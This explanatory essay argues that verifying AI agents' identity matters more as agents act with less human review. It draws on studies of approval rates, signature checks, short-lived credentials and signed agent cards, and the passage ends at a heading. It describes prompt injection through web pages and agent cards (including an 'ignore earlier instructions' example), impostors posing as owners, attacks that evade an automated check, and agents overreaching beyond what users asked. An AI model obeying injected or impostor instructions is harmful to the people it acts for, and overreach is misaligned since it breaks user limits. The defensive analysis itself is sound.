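# Why greater agent autonomy raises the importance of verifying agent identity

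## What agent, autonomy and identity mean here

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions over several steps, such as sending email, running code or paying for something. Some agents wait for a person's approval before each action, but a growing number do not. Agents also take instructions from people and other agents they cannot see, and hand work to them. Verifying an agent's identity means using evidence to check which agent is making a request, who runs it and on whose authority it acts. Standards bodies, payment companies and AI safety researchers have argued that such checks matter more as agents act more independently. People use the main terms of that argument loosely, and "identity" in particular covers several different questions.

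### From chatbot to agent

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to break a group of agents, distinguishes agents, which perform actions, from chat assistants, which describe them. If someone asks a chat assistant for a cheap flight to Lisbon, it replies with text about flights, and the user has to book one. An agent given the same request can open the airline's website, compare fares, fill in the form and pay.

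This is possible because the model has tools, which are functions it can call to run a program, query a service or send a message. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual sequence. The system takes in instructions, fetches further context based on them, processes the results, may take an action, and returns a response. It can repeat this loop many times within one task. The paper does not cover language models that only answer from their training data.

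There is no agreed definition of an agent beyond this. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces inconsistent uses of the word in computer science back to the 1970s and finds that even the leading companies stress different things. OpenAI stresses the result, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic stresses control, with the model directing its own process and use of tools. The disagreement probably matters little for questions of identity, because once a system can do things through tools, someone at the other end has to decide whether to let it.

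### Model, instance, operator, principal

Suppose a traveller tells the agent in a travel company's app to book a return flight to Lisbon for no more than £800, then goes to bed. The agent hands the flight search to one subagent and the payment to another. An agent that divides up a task is an orchestrator, and the agents it hands the parts to are subagents. This example is invented, but companies have similar uses in mind. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes a Google scenario in which a traveller sets a budget and an agent coordinates flights and hotels, although the traveller in that scenario approves the bookings.

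The model underneath the travel agent is essentially a very large file of numbers, which an AI developer produced by training and which many other businesses may also use. The travel company adds instructions, tools and permissions to turn the model into an agent. Each running copy of that agent, with its own context and history, is an instance. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a single configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. On a busy evening, the company could have several thousand copies of one flight-search agent working for different customers.

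In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) tie an instance to a user and a history of interaction, so it corresponds roughly to one chat session. They care about this level of detail because copies of the same system can behave differently if their users gave different instructions, an attacker hijacked one copy, or one malfunctioned. Knowing that a request comes from a well-tested model, or even from a reputable company's agent, does not establish that this particular copy is still doing what its user wanted.

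The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent, here the travel company. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the traveller. One person can be both, as when someone runs an open-source agent on a home computer for their own errands. Shapira and colleagues use "owner" for the person who sets up an agent, controls it and can withdraw its permissions, which in their study mostly covers both roles. They use a separate term, "provider", for the company that supplies the model. Operators can also form chains. Chan and colleagues mention one company running a system for a second company, which modifies it and offers it to users. The flight-search subagent might well belong to a supplier the traveller has never heard of.

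### What counts as autonomy

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent's consequential actions take effect without a person reviewing them first, and it can be treated as a share of those actions. Suppose the travel agent loads sixty web pages, then sends the traveller's passport details to the airline, reserves a seat and pays. If the traveller had stayed up to confirm the payment, two of the three consequential actions would have taken effect unreviewed. With the traveller asleep, all three do. If we also counted the page loads, the shares would be 62 out of 63 and 63 out of 63, which are almost the same.

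Real use is similarly lopsided. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls from its customers' systems. About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Irreversibility is one sign that an action is consequential, as are spending money and disclosing personal data, but deciding which actions count as consequential is a matter of judgement.

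Clicking "approve" may involve little actual reviewing. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless. But when Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one plainly dangerous command each in the middle of a session, only 13.6% of them stopped it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making that check the default in place of step-by-step approval. Under the definition above, this change increases autonomy because no person looks at the action first, even though it seems to make the product safer.

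Autonomy is also separate from skill. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat it as something a developer chooses, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. They also separate autonomy from agency, which is the range of things an agent can reach. In their example, an agent that can only call a calculator but runs all day unwatched has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask has the reverse. The calculator example also supports including the word "consequential" in the definition used here, since few people need to know whose agent did a sum. Their definition is looser than this one because it measures independence from the "user", who may be another AI. They would count a payment subagent as less autonomous if it checks back with its orchestrator, even though no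 person has reviewed anything.

Running time is an imperfect proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges, though it is easy to measure. Anthropic found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code, the top 0.1%, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. But a faster model finishes the same work sooner, and subagents working in parallel reduce the running time without any increase in supervision. The often-quoted "time horizons" from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measure tasks by how long they would take a human. METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a human that long. It does not measure how long the model runs or who supervises it.

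Several researchers have proposed scales of autonomy. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving vehicles:

- L0, no autonomy: a factory arm repeats a fixed sequence of motions even if the part is missing.
- L1, support: a grammar checker suggests corrections and the user accepts or rejects them.
- L2, occasional autonomy: a robotic vacuum maps and cleans a room by itself, but needs a person's help with new obstacles or to resume after a pause.
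- L3, limited autonomy: a surgical robot stitches a wound by itself and calls the surgeon back if there is unexpected bleeding.
- L4, full autonomy under constraints: a warehouse robot manages stock inside a fenced site, and supervisors can override it.
- L5, full autonomy: a system runs a farm's planting, irrigation and harvest without human oversight.

The step from L2 to L3 matters most for software agents. An L3 system detects when a situation exceeds what it can handle and hands control back, whereas an L2 system gets stuck or carries on. Shapira and colleagues judged their own agents to be at L2. The agents sent email, ran commands and managed files, but did not reliably recognise when they should defer to their owners. An agent can therefore rate low on Mirsky's scale and still take a high share of its actions without review, because it goes ahead when it should stop and ask.

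### Five questions inside "identity"

Whoever receives an agent's request must decide whether to act on it. This relying party may be a person, a service such as an airline's website, or another agent. It usually first sees a displayed identity, a name or label that nobody has checked. A verified identity is a claim that the relying party has checked against evidence, often a credential, which is a secret or a signed statement that the other side presents. Even then, the question "who is this?" can have five different meanings.

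| Question | Answer in the travel case | Kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an AI? | Yes, the traveller is asleep | Authentication |
| Which instance is it? | The payment subagent that started for this booking | Authentication; attribution afterwards |
| Who runs it? | The travel company | Authentication; attribution afterwards |
| For whom does it act? | The traveller | Authentication, with proof of delegation; attribution afterwards |
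| What may it do? | Pay for one return flight, up to £800 in all | Authorization |

Authentication is checking that a party is who it claims to be. Authorization is deciding what a party is allowed to do. Attribution is tracing an action back to the instance, operator and principal behind it. It is harder to establish whom an agent acts for, because a relying party may identify both the agent and the traveller it claims to act for and still have no evidence that the traveller sent it. The relying party needs proof of delegation, which is the passing of some of one's authority to an agent or from one agent to another.

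Booth and colleagues likewise list identification, authentication, authorization, delegation and the logging of actions as separate problems. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's later design rules, from October 2026, under which every agent has its own identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.

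Many existing mechanisms settle only one of the five questions, and Chan and colleagues discuss several. A CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, is meant to detect a machine but does not identify which one. A user account separates one customer's activity from another's but cannot distinguish between two agents working for the same customer. The access tokens that programs present to online services usually belong to a user or a device and do not follow an agent from one service to the next. If a request identifies the AI system only by name, an attacker can copy that name. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post, adds that a fixed access key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains the key can use it.

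### The five questions on the way to Lisbon

When the traveller types the instruction, the answers are easy because they know the app contains an AI, they opened this session, they can see the company's name, and they have just set the limit. At this point, the harder check is for the agent, which has to establish that the person typing is the account holder.

Next the search subagent queries the airline's website. The airline may want to know whether it is serving a customer or a bot, and who runs the bot if it sends too many requests. It has little need to know which of several thousand instances sent the query, or for which traveller. The subagent should have permission only to read fares. A mistake about any of this wastes some of the airline's computing time.

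The subagent then reports a fare of £640, which makes the orchestrator the relying party. The message is labelled "flight search", and an AI sender is expected, but the orchestrator needs to check whether it came from the instance it started for this traveller or from some other program with the same label. If an outside supplier runs the search, it also matters whether the result serves the traveller or a ticket seller who pays the supplier. The sender is allowed to report a price but not to order a payment.

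The payment subagent faces a similar decision when the orchestrator tells it to pay. It needs to check that the instruction comes from the instance working for this traveller, that the travel company runs that instance, and how much of the £800 is left. If the message contains only an amount and an airline, the orchestrator has not passed on the spending limit.

All five questions matter at the airline's checkout, because the agent is about to make a payment. Card payments were designed for a human who presses "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification that Google announced in September 2025, is meant to replace that assumption. It gives separate roles to the user, the shopping agent, the digital wallet that holds the card details, and the merchant. The card network always learns that an agent is involved and whether the human was present. Buyers who will be absent can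 sign a statement in advance that specifies what the agent may buy and when that permission expires.

The payment subagent could also log in with the traveller's own password, which NIST describes as a common pattern. The airline would then mistake the subagent for a returning human customer, and would have no reason to ask which AI instance it is or who runs it.

Suppose the traveller wakes up to two charges of £640. Each is under £800, but together they are well over that. The traveller will want to know whether one instance paid twice or two instances paid once each, and whether the travel company or a supplier was running them. If both payments were made with the traveller's password, the airline's records will show only that the traveller bought two tickets.

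## Why less human supervision puts more weight on identity checks

If the traveller had stayed up to approve each payment, they would probably have stopped the second charge of £640. They might also have noticed if the money was going to somebody other than the airline. The main argument for verifying the identity of autonomous agents begins with this side benefit of supervision:

1. A person who reviews each step also catches impostors and misdirected requests.
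2. Autonomy removes that review.
3. Autonomy also raises the number, speed and reach of an agent's actions before anyone looks at them.
4. Other parties must then rely on what the agent presents to them.
5. Redress, when something goes wrong, needs a traceable person or organisation.

The conclusion is that a weak identity check does more damage as agents become more autonomous. Someone could accept that every agent needs a good identity check, supervised or not, and still doubt that autonomy makes much difference.

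### Who makes each point

The designers of AP2, a payments protocol, argue that authentication and liability depend on a human buyer's direct involvement, an assumption that autonomous agents "shatter". When the buyer is present for an AP2 purchase, they see the final basket and sign it on their own device. The signature is meant to prove consent, but seeing the basket also gives them a chance to spot a wrong item or an unfamiliar seller.

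South (2025) argues that people cannot approve every action their agents take, since one user might have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. The paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops standards for logging in to online services. Payment standards are also moving toward less human review. The first version of the AP2 protocol covered only buyers who were present. In April 2026 Google released a version with "Human Not Present" payments and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards. Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that a buyer's signed instructions start out "open", with a budget and a list of allowed payment methods. At checkout they "close" on an exact amount, which the agent can authorize itself.

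South also gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget around to get more clicks. Within seconds the agent makes hundreds of calls that pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds. South worries that such an agent acts with a human's authority at machine speed and can pass that authority on to further agents, so one compromised identity could affect many of them. AP2's designers also warn that an agent may obtain a payment token long before it buys anything, which gives a thief more time to use it.

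*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital's agent that sends treatment details to an insurer's agent. If neither can authenticate the other, a third agent could pose as the hospital and file fraudulent claims. The insurer's agent might also reject genuine claims because it cannot tell them from fraudulent ones. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that a business that accepts an unregistered agent does not know who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, or whether it is still the agent the customer set up. *Provable Authority* (2026) adds that the relying party has to check the agent and the person behind it together, since a compromised program can misuse a valid permission.

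This reliance varies in degree, however. Under AP2, a merchant who doubts an absent buyer's instructions can require the buyer to return and confirm them, and a bank can require the extra confirmation already familiar to online shoppers. Each confirmation restores human review for one purchase. Requiring confirmations also loses some sales, so merchants have a reason to do it sparingly.

The point about redress comes mainly from lawyers. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone who lets an app improve their home internet connection. The app starts seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's. An agent that gave its name as a version of Claude had approved the arrangement, and nobody can say whose it was. Arbel and colleagues call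 the missing link "thin" identity, which ties each action of an AI to a human principal, and compare it to the rules that make banks identify their customers. They also want a "thick" identity that would let courts penalise AI agents directly, but the argument here does not depend on it.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare the thin kind of link to a car's number plate. The name behind it could be available only to authorised parties. They also expect people to be more willing to deal with an agent when recourse for harm is available, much as passengers accept lifts from strangers whose identity a ride-hailing company has checked.

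Redress matters for supervised agents too, but autonomy probably makes it harder. A person who approves an action can later say what they agreed to and when. Without an approver, an investigator has only the records. In the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, for example, the attack traffic did not identify who was running the agent.

### An illustrative model

A simple formula shows how these points interact:

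Expected loss = N · q · m · (1 − h·r) · H

- N is the number of requests.
- q is the share of requests that come with a false identity.
- m is the chance that the identity check misses a false identity.
- r is the share of requests that a person reviews. If every request is consequential, autonomy is 1 − r.
- h is the chance that the reviewer catches a false identity that the check missed.
- H is the harm from each one that gets through.

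Suppose 1% of 200 requests, or two, come from impostors, and each impostor that succeeds costs £500. The identity check misses 20% of impostors, so on average 0.4 get past it. If nobody reviews the requests, the expected loss is £200. If a person reviews all of them and catches 90% of the impostors that the check missed, the expected loss is £20.

A better check that misses only 10% would halve both losses. That saves £10 when a person reviews everything and £100 when nobody does, so the same improvement is worth ten times as much for the fully autonomous agent.

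But suppose the reviewer catches only 10%. The expected loss is then £180 with full review and £200 with none, and the better check saves £90 with full review and £100 without it. Removing a reviewer who catches so little makes little difference. In general, going from full review to none multiplies the value of a better check by 1/(1 − h), where h is the share the reviewer catches.

The number of requests has a separate effect. An agent that no longer waits for approval might handle 2,000 requests instead of 200. With no review, the expected loss is then £2,000, and the better check saves £1,000. That is about eleven times the £90 it saved with the poor reviewer. Nearly all of the increase comes from the extra requests, since the saving per request barely changes. So removing review can make the better check much more valuable overall, even if people review badly.

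The model holds q at 1% however weak the check is, although a service with weak checks would probably attract more impostors. It treats every false request as equally harmful and assumes that people choose which requests to review at random. In practice they can focus on payments and deletions, so a small amount of review may be worth more than r suggests. The model ignores the reviewer's time and the honest requests that the check turns away, and it assumes that nobody steps in after the first loss. It also leaves out redress, although being able to find the culprit could lower H, if victims recover their money, or q, if it deters people from trying.

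### How well people review agents' actions

One objection to the first premise is that people approve requests by habit. If they do, h is low and supervision never protected much against impostors.

Anthropic's experiment, in which paid testers let most of the dangerous commands through, supports the objection. The testers also got worse as they went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Approving a command in the test environment could not hurt their own projects, which may have made them careless. Anthropic also sells the product that the results favour. Still, the decline fits *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

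Reviewers did better in other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of the agent's eighteen actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven on average, but the rate varied widely by action. Of the 34 people in that group, 30 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Many of them may have thought the phone call was helpful, which makes overreach less clear-cut than impersonation.

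What the reviewer sees makes a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each review twelve agent requests, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user has told an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer can't tell from the request alone that it is unsafe.

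Hossain and colleagues compared four displays. People approved 55% of unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 43.3% with the exact details of the action added, and 32.5% with the user's original instructions and a full log. They approved 24.2% with the best display, which linked the log entries to a plain statement of what the action would do. Most of the gain came from giving people more information, and the researchers could not rule out that linking the log to the statement made no difference. Between the conventional prompt and the best display, median decision time roughly doubled, from 16 to 33 seconds, and approval of legitimate requests fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%. On average, half the requests these reviewers saw were unsafe, a far higher share than most users face, which probably kept them alert.

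Real accidents involve both missing review and poor prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge the request. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

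Putting the experimental catch rates into the model gives the following figures. For comparison, with no review, the loss is £200 and the better check saves £100.

| Study and setting | Share caught (h) | Loss if a person reviews everything | Saving from halving m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, dangerous commands | 13.6% | £173 | £86 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45.0% | £110 | £55 |
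| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | £81 | £40 |
| Hossain and colleagues, best display | 75.8% | £48 | £24 |

On these figures, removing review makes a better identity check between 1.2 and 4 times as valuable, compared with ten times if review had a 90% catch rate.

The table probably overstates how well human reviewers would catch impostors, because these studies tested dangerous commands, data leaks and overreach rather than false identities. An impostor may be harder to spot, since a message from a fake colleague can ask for something ordinary. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), which comes closer to testing this, only 2.7% of 303 participants correctly identified deception that reached them through a compromised agent.

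Anthropic's results also cast doubt on the model's assumption that the check and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. Human testers stopped 137 (15%) of the commands that the check blocked, but only 6 (5%) of those it missed. Commands that get past a program may also be harder for people to recognise. If identity checks behave the same way, adding a person behind the check helps less than the formula implies.

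None of these experiments varies autonomy while holding an identity check fixed. Yan's comes closest, but none of its groups had an identity check. In a second group, an AI model let eight of the eighteen actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. These users got little more than half as many prompts, yet they blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no more than the people who were asked about every action. In a third group, users wrote standing rules in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions referred to them. A direct test would send the same mix of genuine and false requests to the same agent, keep the identity check's miss rate constant, and change only the share of actions that a person approves. Until someone runs that test, the claim that autonomy makes identity checks more valuable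 is an inference from separate pieces of evidence.

### Does autonomy really remove review?

People can approve fewer of an agent's actions individually and still oversee its work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and allow more as they gain experience. Anthropic also found that by June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission prompts switched off. Yet experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) interprets this as oversight changing form, with people watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

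People also review some things more closely than others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The 39% suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't measure how well they catch problems, since they can reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach.

Whether human oversight stops an impostor depends partly on when it happens. Someone who interrupts a coding agent halfway through a bad edit can usually undo the edit. But an impostor who asks an agent for a customer list needs only one reply, and interrupting the agent afterwards does not get the list back. Approving the agent's plan beforehand can also miss an impostor, because the agent may not yet have met the people and programs it will deal with.

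*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) points out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, once it applies to high-risk systems, will require stronger human oversight of more autonomous ones. This is compatible with the better identity checks argued for above, and oversight partly depends on identity. Article 14 requires overseers with the authority to halt the system, so an agent that runs under its own account with no person empowered to stop it would break the rule even if nobody attacked it.

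### Are agents any different from people and ordinary software?

People have always been able to lie about who they are online. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) grants that agents are "not inherently more anonymous than humans", since they use many of the same accounts and networks and leave many similar traces. Chan and colleagues note that when an agent uses a service that requires a login, its actions are already attributable to the user by default. But some of those logins lead only to a pseudonym, and agents that deal with each other have no comparable system.

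Chocron and colleagues reply that the evidence is split between the victim, who sees what the agent did, and the company that supplies the model, which has logs linked to an account. Neither can easily match the agent's actions to the logs. Investigators can usually do so for a single incident by combining records and using legal powers. The researchers worry about what happens when there are far too many incidents for that, and they compare the problem to software security, where reports of new vulnerabilities rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST processed nearly 42,000 of them in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and its backlog still grew.

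Human attackers are also hard to trace, as the researchers acknowledge, so autonomy makes an existing problem bigger and faster. The premise about redress is therefore linked to autonomy mostly through the premise about the number and speed of actions. If agents caused few incidents, existing methods of investigation might be enough.

Ordinary software is a harder comparison because programs have run unattended for decades, making backups and moving payments overnight, and they log in with their own credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million accounts and keys belonging to programs and devices, which found 144 of these for every human identity. South and colleagues acknowledge that delegating to an agent need not look very different from letting a calendar app read your calendar.

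Part of the reason is that a conventional program's credential is a better guide to what the program will do next. If a backup program logs in, it will almost certainly make a backup. South stresses that agents decide what to do while they are running and work from loose instructions, such as a forwarded email thread or a voice message with a scanned invoice. Something an agent reads along the way can also redirect it. Confirming that a request comes from the genuine agent therefore gives a relying party weaker evidence that the request is legitimate. This difference is arguably more about authorization than identity. In *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026) make the formal point that authenticating an agent does not establish that a particular request is allowed.

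The backup program has a credential because nobody is there at 3 a.m. to vouch for it. This suggests that an older rule, that unattended software needs an identity, also covers agents. Many organisations do not yet follow it. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A shared key may be tolerable when every program that uses it does one predictable thing. But if several agents share a key and one sends a strange request, nobody can tell from the key alone which agent sent it.

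### When a program does the reviewing

A program might also review an agent's actions more consistently than a person would, so greater autonomy could come with better review. Anthropic's check caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did, and it did not get worse over long sessions. In the model above, if a program caught impostors at the same 89% rate, the expected loss would be £22 with no person involved, compared with £173 with a human reviewer as weak as Anthropic's testers.

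Some evidence from real use supports this. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Where people approved actions by hand, 6.3% of these sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% where the automated check was on. Users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, also wrote attacks designed to get past the check, and the check missed 7% of them even after Anthropic strengthened it.

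Anthropic's check is a good objection to the idea that removing human supervision leaves nothing in its place, but it is weaker evidence that identity matters less. The check covers whether a command is destructive, whether it matches what the user wanted, and whether code is about to be sent somewhere public. If the agent has mistaken an impostor for its user, the impostor's request can pass all of these tests, because the agent treats what the impostor wants as what the user wants. In experiments by Shapira and colleagues, agents obeyed someone posing as their owner.

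A person can sometimes recover from that kind of mistake with knowledge the agent lacks, such as that a colleague is on holiday or that they never sent the instruction. A program can do the same only if it has access to the facts. It could compare a request with a calendar, ring the supposed sender on a known number, or verify a signature. Only the signature check works at an agent's speed between organisations that share no other records.

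## What an identity check on an agent can prove

Suppose the airline receives a validly signed request from the traveller's payment subagent. The airline now knows that the sender controls a particular secret key. It may also want to know whether the sender is the travel company's agent, whether it runs the model it is supposed to, and whether anyone has tampered with its instructions. The key alone cannot answer these questions, because the answers depend on what someone trustworthy has linked to the key, and when.

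### An identifier and its attributes

In Chan and colleagues' proposal for AI IDs, each ID has an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier is a unique string that refers to one instance and, in the simplest version, combines a code for the system with a code for the instance. The attributes are any information that might help somebody deal with that instance, such as who deploys it, how the system did in safety tests, what incidents it has caused and which other instance started it. Similarly, a regulator can use an aircraft's tail number to look up its maintenance history.

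Chan and colleagues set four conditions for trusting an ID. If the travel company writes the payment subagent's ID, the airline needs all of these to be true:

1. The ID that arrives is the same as the one the author created.
2. The author really is the travel company.
3. The ID belongs to the instance that presented it.
4. The airline trusts the travel company.

An attacker can break any of the first three:

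| Attack | In the travel case | Existing defence |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | Someone on the network deletes an incident from the subagent's ID before it reaches the airline | An encrypted connection, as on any "https" website |
| ID spoofing | A fraudster invents an ID and names the travel company as its author | The company's digital signature, with a third party vouching for its key |
| Instance spoofing | A fraudster copies the subagent's genuine ID and attaches it to a different program | A cryptographic link between the ID and what the instance sends |

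Instance spoofing is probably the easiest to overlook, since the ID is genuine. The subagent shows its ID to every website it deals with, so any of them could copy it. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes workflows that don't check an ID and identify an agent only by its position, so any program that answers at the right point passes as the agent.

An ID can meet all four conditions and still be wrong, because an honest author can make mistakes or let the information go out of date. Chan and colleagues noted in April 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described its safety testing. An ID that linked to that document would have been verifiable but partly out of date.

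### A signature check, step by step

Digital signatures use a pair of keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and anyone may have the public key. The agent computes

s = Sign(private key, message)

and the relying party computes Verify(public key, message, s), which returns true or false. Without the private key, it is practically impossible to produce a signature that passes.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, describe a check of this kind between two agents. If the airline used it on the payment subagent, it would go as follows:

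1. The airline generates a new random number and sends it to the subagent.
2. The subagent puts that number in a reply with its credentials and signs the reply with its private key.
3. The airline looks up the public key registered under the subagent's identifier and checks the signature.
4. It checks that the number in the reply is the one it just sent. An attacker who replays a recording of an earlier reply fails here.
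5. It checks that a trusted issuer signed each credential.
6. It checks that each credential names this subagent, so that a credential stolen from another agent fails.
7. It checks that no credential has expired.

An issuer may also need to revoke a credential before it expires, for example after a theft. The airline can check a list of revoked credentials, or the issuer can send out a notice as soon as it revokes one. Otsuka and colleagues describe a protocol for such notices and argue that agents need them because an agent's task can run longer than anyone watches it. A credential can also expire too soon, in the middle of a long task. South recommends ways to renew credentials without giving the agent more access than it needs.

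The lookup in step 3 also has to return the right key. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) makes the identifier a hash (a short fingerprint) of the public key, so nobody can pass off a different key under the same identifier. But the fingerprint does not show whose key it is, so somebody still has to certify the key's connection to the travel company. The proposal also does not cover replacing keys, which is awkward in this design because a new key would produce a new identifier. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each agent a second, administrative key, whose holder can replace the everyday key without changing the identifier.

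If every step succeeds, the airline knows that the sender could use the private key at the time of the check, and that an issuer it trusts had earlier vouched for certain facts about the key's holder. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of the AP2 payments protocol, stresses that a valid signature does not prove that the principal approved the action. In one attack it describes, the user approves a decoy on a hijacked screen while the system puts a genuine signature on a different purchase that the user never sees.

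The signature would also look the same if the travel company changed the model or if an attacker changed the agent's instructions. For example, the payment subagent might read a hidden command on a ticket seller's page and start working for the seller. It would still hold its private key and could pass all seven steps.

Xu and colleagues try to check more than the key. Before an issuer certifies which model an agent uses, it sends the agent a fresh prompt and looks for a watermark, a hidden pattern that the model leaves in its text. The issuer checks only when it issues the credential, so a later change of model could go unnoticed.

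The agents can run two further checks when they meet. One agent can set the other a small test, such as summarising a text, looking up the date with one tool and computing a hash with another. A correct answer shows that the tools work, although the agent might have passed the job to another system. The two can also compare hashes of their conversation to check that neither has lost part of it. But the airline can only compare text it also has, which would normally exclude the subagent's private instructions.

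### Short-lived credentials for running programs

A key that works for years is worth stealing, so many companies already use shorter-lived credentials for ordinary software. Standards bodies are extending the idea to agents. The most developed version is a standard called SPIFFE, and a program called SPIRE issues the credentials.

Otsuka and colleagues explain how SPIRE works. It runs a small helper on each of the company's machines. When the payment subagent starts and asks for a credential, SPIRE checks which user account it runs under, the fingerprint of its software package and which cloud machine it is on. If these match what the company has registered, SPIRE issues the credential. Another program on the same machine cannot get the credential just by asking.

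Two programs with such credentials can open an encrypted connection and prove their identities to each other. But if the subagent's request goes through a gateway first, the airline's connection is with the gateway. A newer kind of token deals with this by having the subagent sign each request separately. The signature covers the address, the time and a single-use number. A thief who copies the token can't use it for a new request without the subagent's private key.

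This shows the airline that the request came from a process that the travel company's own systems recognised as its payment program. Otsuka and colleagues write that it "authenticates the container and not the content". The software fingerprint covers the code in the package, but not anything the agent reads after it starts. It also does not cover the model if the model runs on another company's servers, as it often does.

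### Agent cards

The orchestrator has to find an outside supplier before it can hand off the flight search. Under Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025, a supplier can publish an agent card, a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's name, what it can do and how to reach it. The orchestrator's model reads the card and decides whether to use the agent, with no person involved.

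Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, probed 36.1 million internet domains and found only 310 cards. Version 1.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields for a card and requires eight of them. The signature is optional. Without a signature, the orchestrator can use the encrypted connection to confirm which website served the card. But *card signing*, a documentation page for the open-source agent project AG2, notes that this protects only the connection. A signature stays with the card when somebody stores it or passes it on through a directory.

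To check a signed card, the orchestrator first puts the text into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order don't matter. It then fetches the key named in the signature from a published set and uses that key to verify the signature, according to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation. The orchestrator needs an independent reason to trust that set of keys. Otherwise, an attacker can substitute a false card, sign it with their own key, and direct the orchestrator to their own key set.

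A valid signature shows that the key holder published exactly this card, but the card may still be false. A supplier can sign a claim of 94.7% accuracy that it has never tested. It can describe its agent as a weather assistant but list cryptocurrency trading among the agent's skills, or include an instruction for the orchestrator's model to ignore its earlier instructions. Otsuka and colleagues note that no third party vouches for the supplier's claims about the model or the agent's behavior.

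Guirao Aguilera and colleagues built a checker that uses an AI model to read cards for signs of manipulation. The best model caught 97.0% of the attacks planted in real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the harmless ones. On a separate set of invented cards, detection varied widely across nine models, from 25.8% to 92.3% of the attacks. Such a checker is useful against hidden commands and mismatched skills, but less useful against a plausible lie about accuracy, which someone would have to test by using the agent.

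### Evidence of what the agent ran

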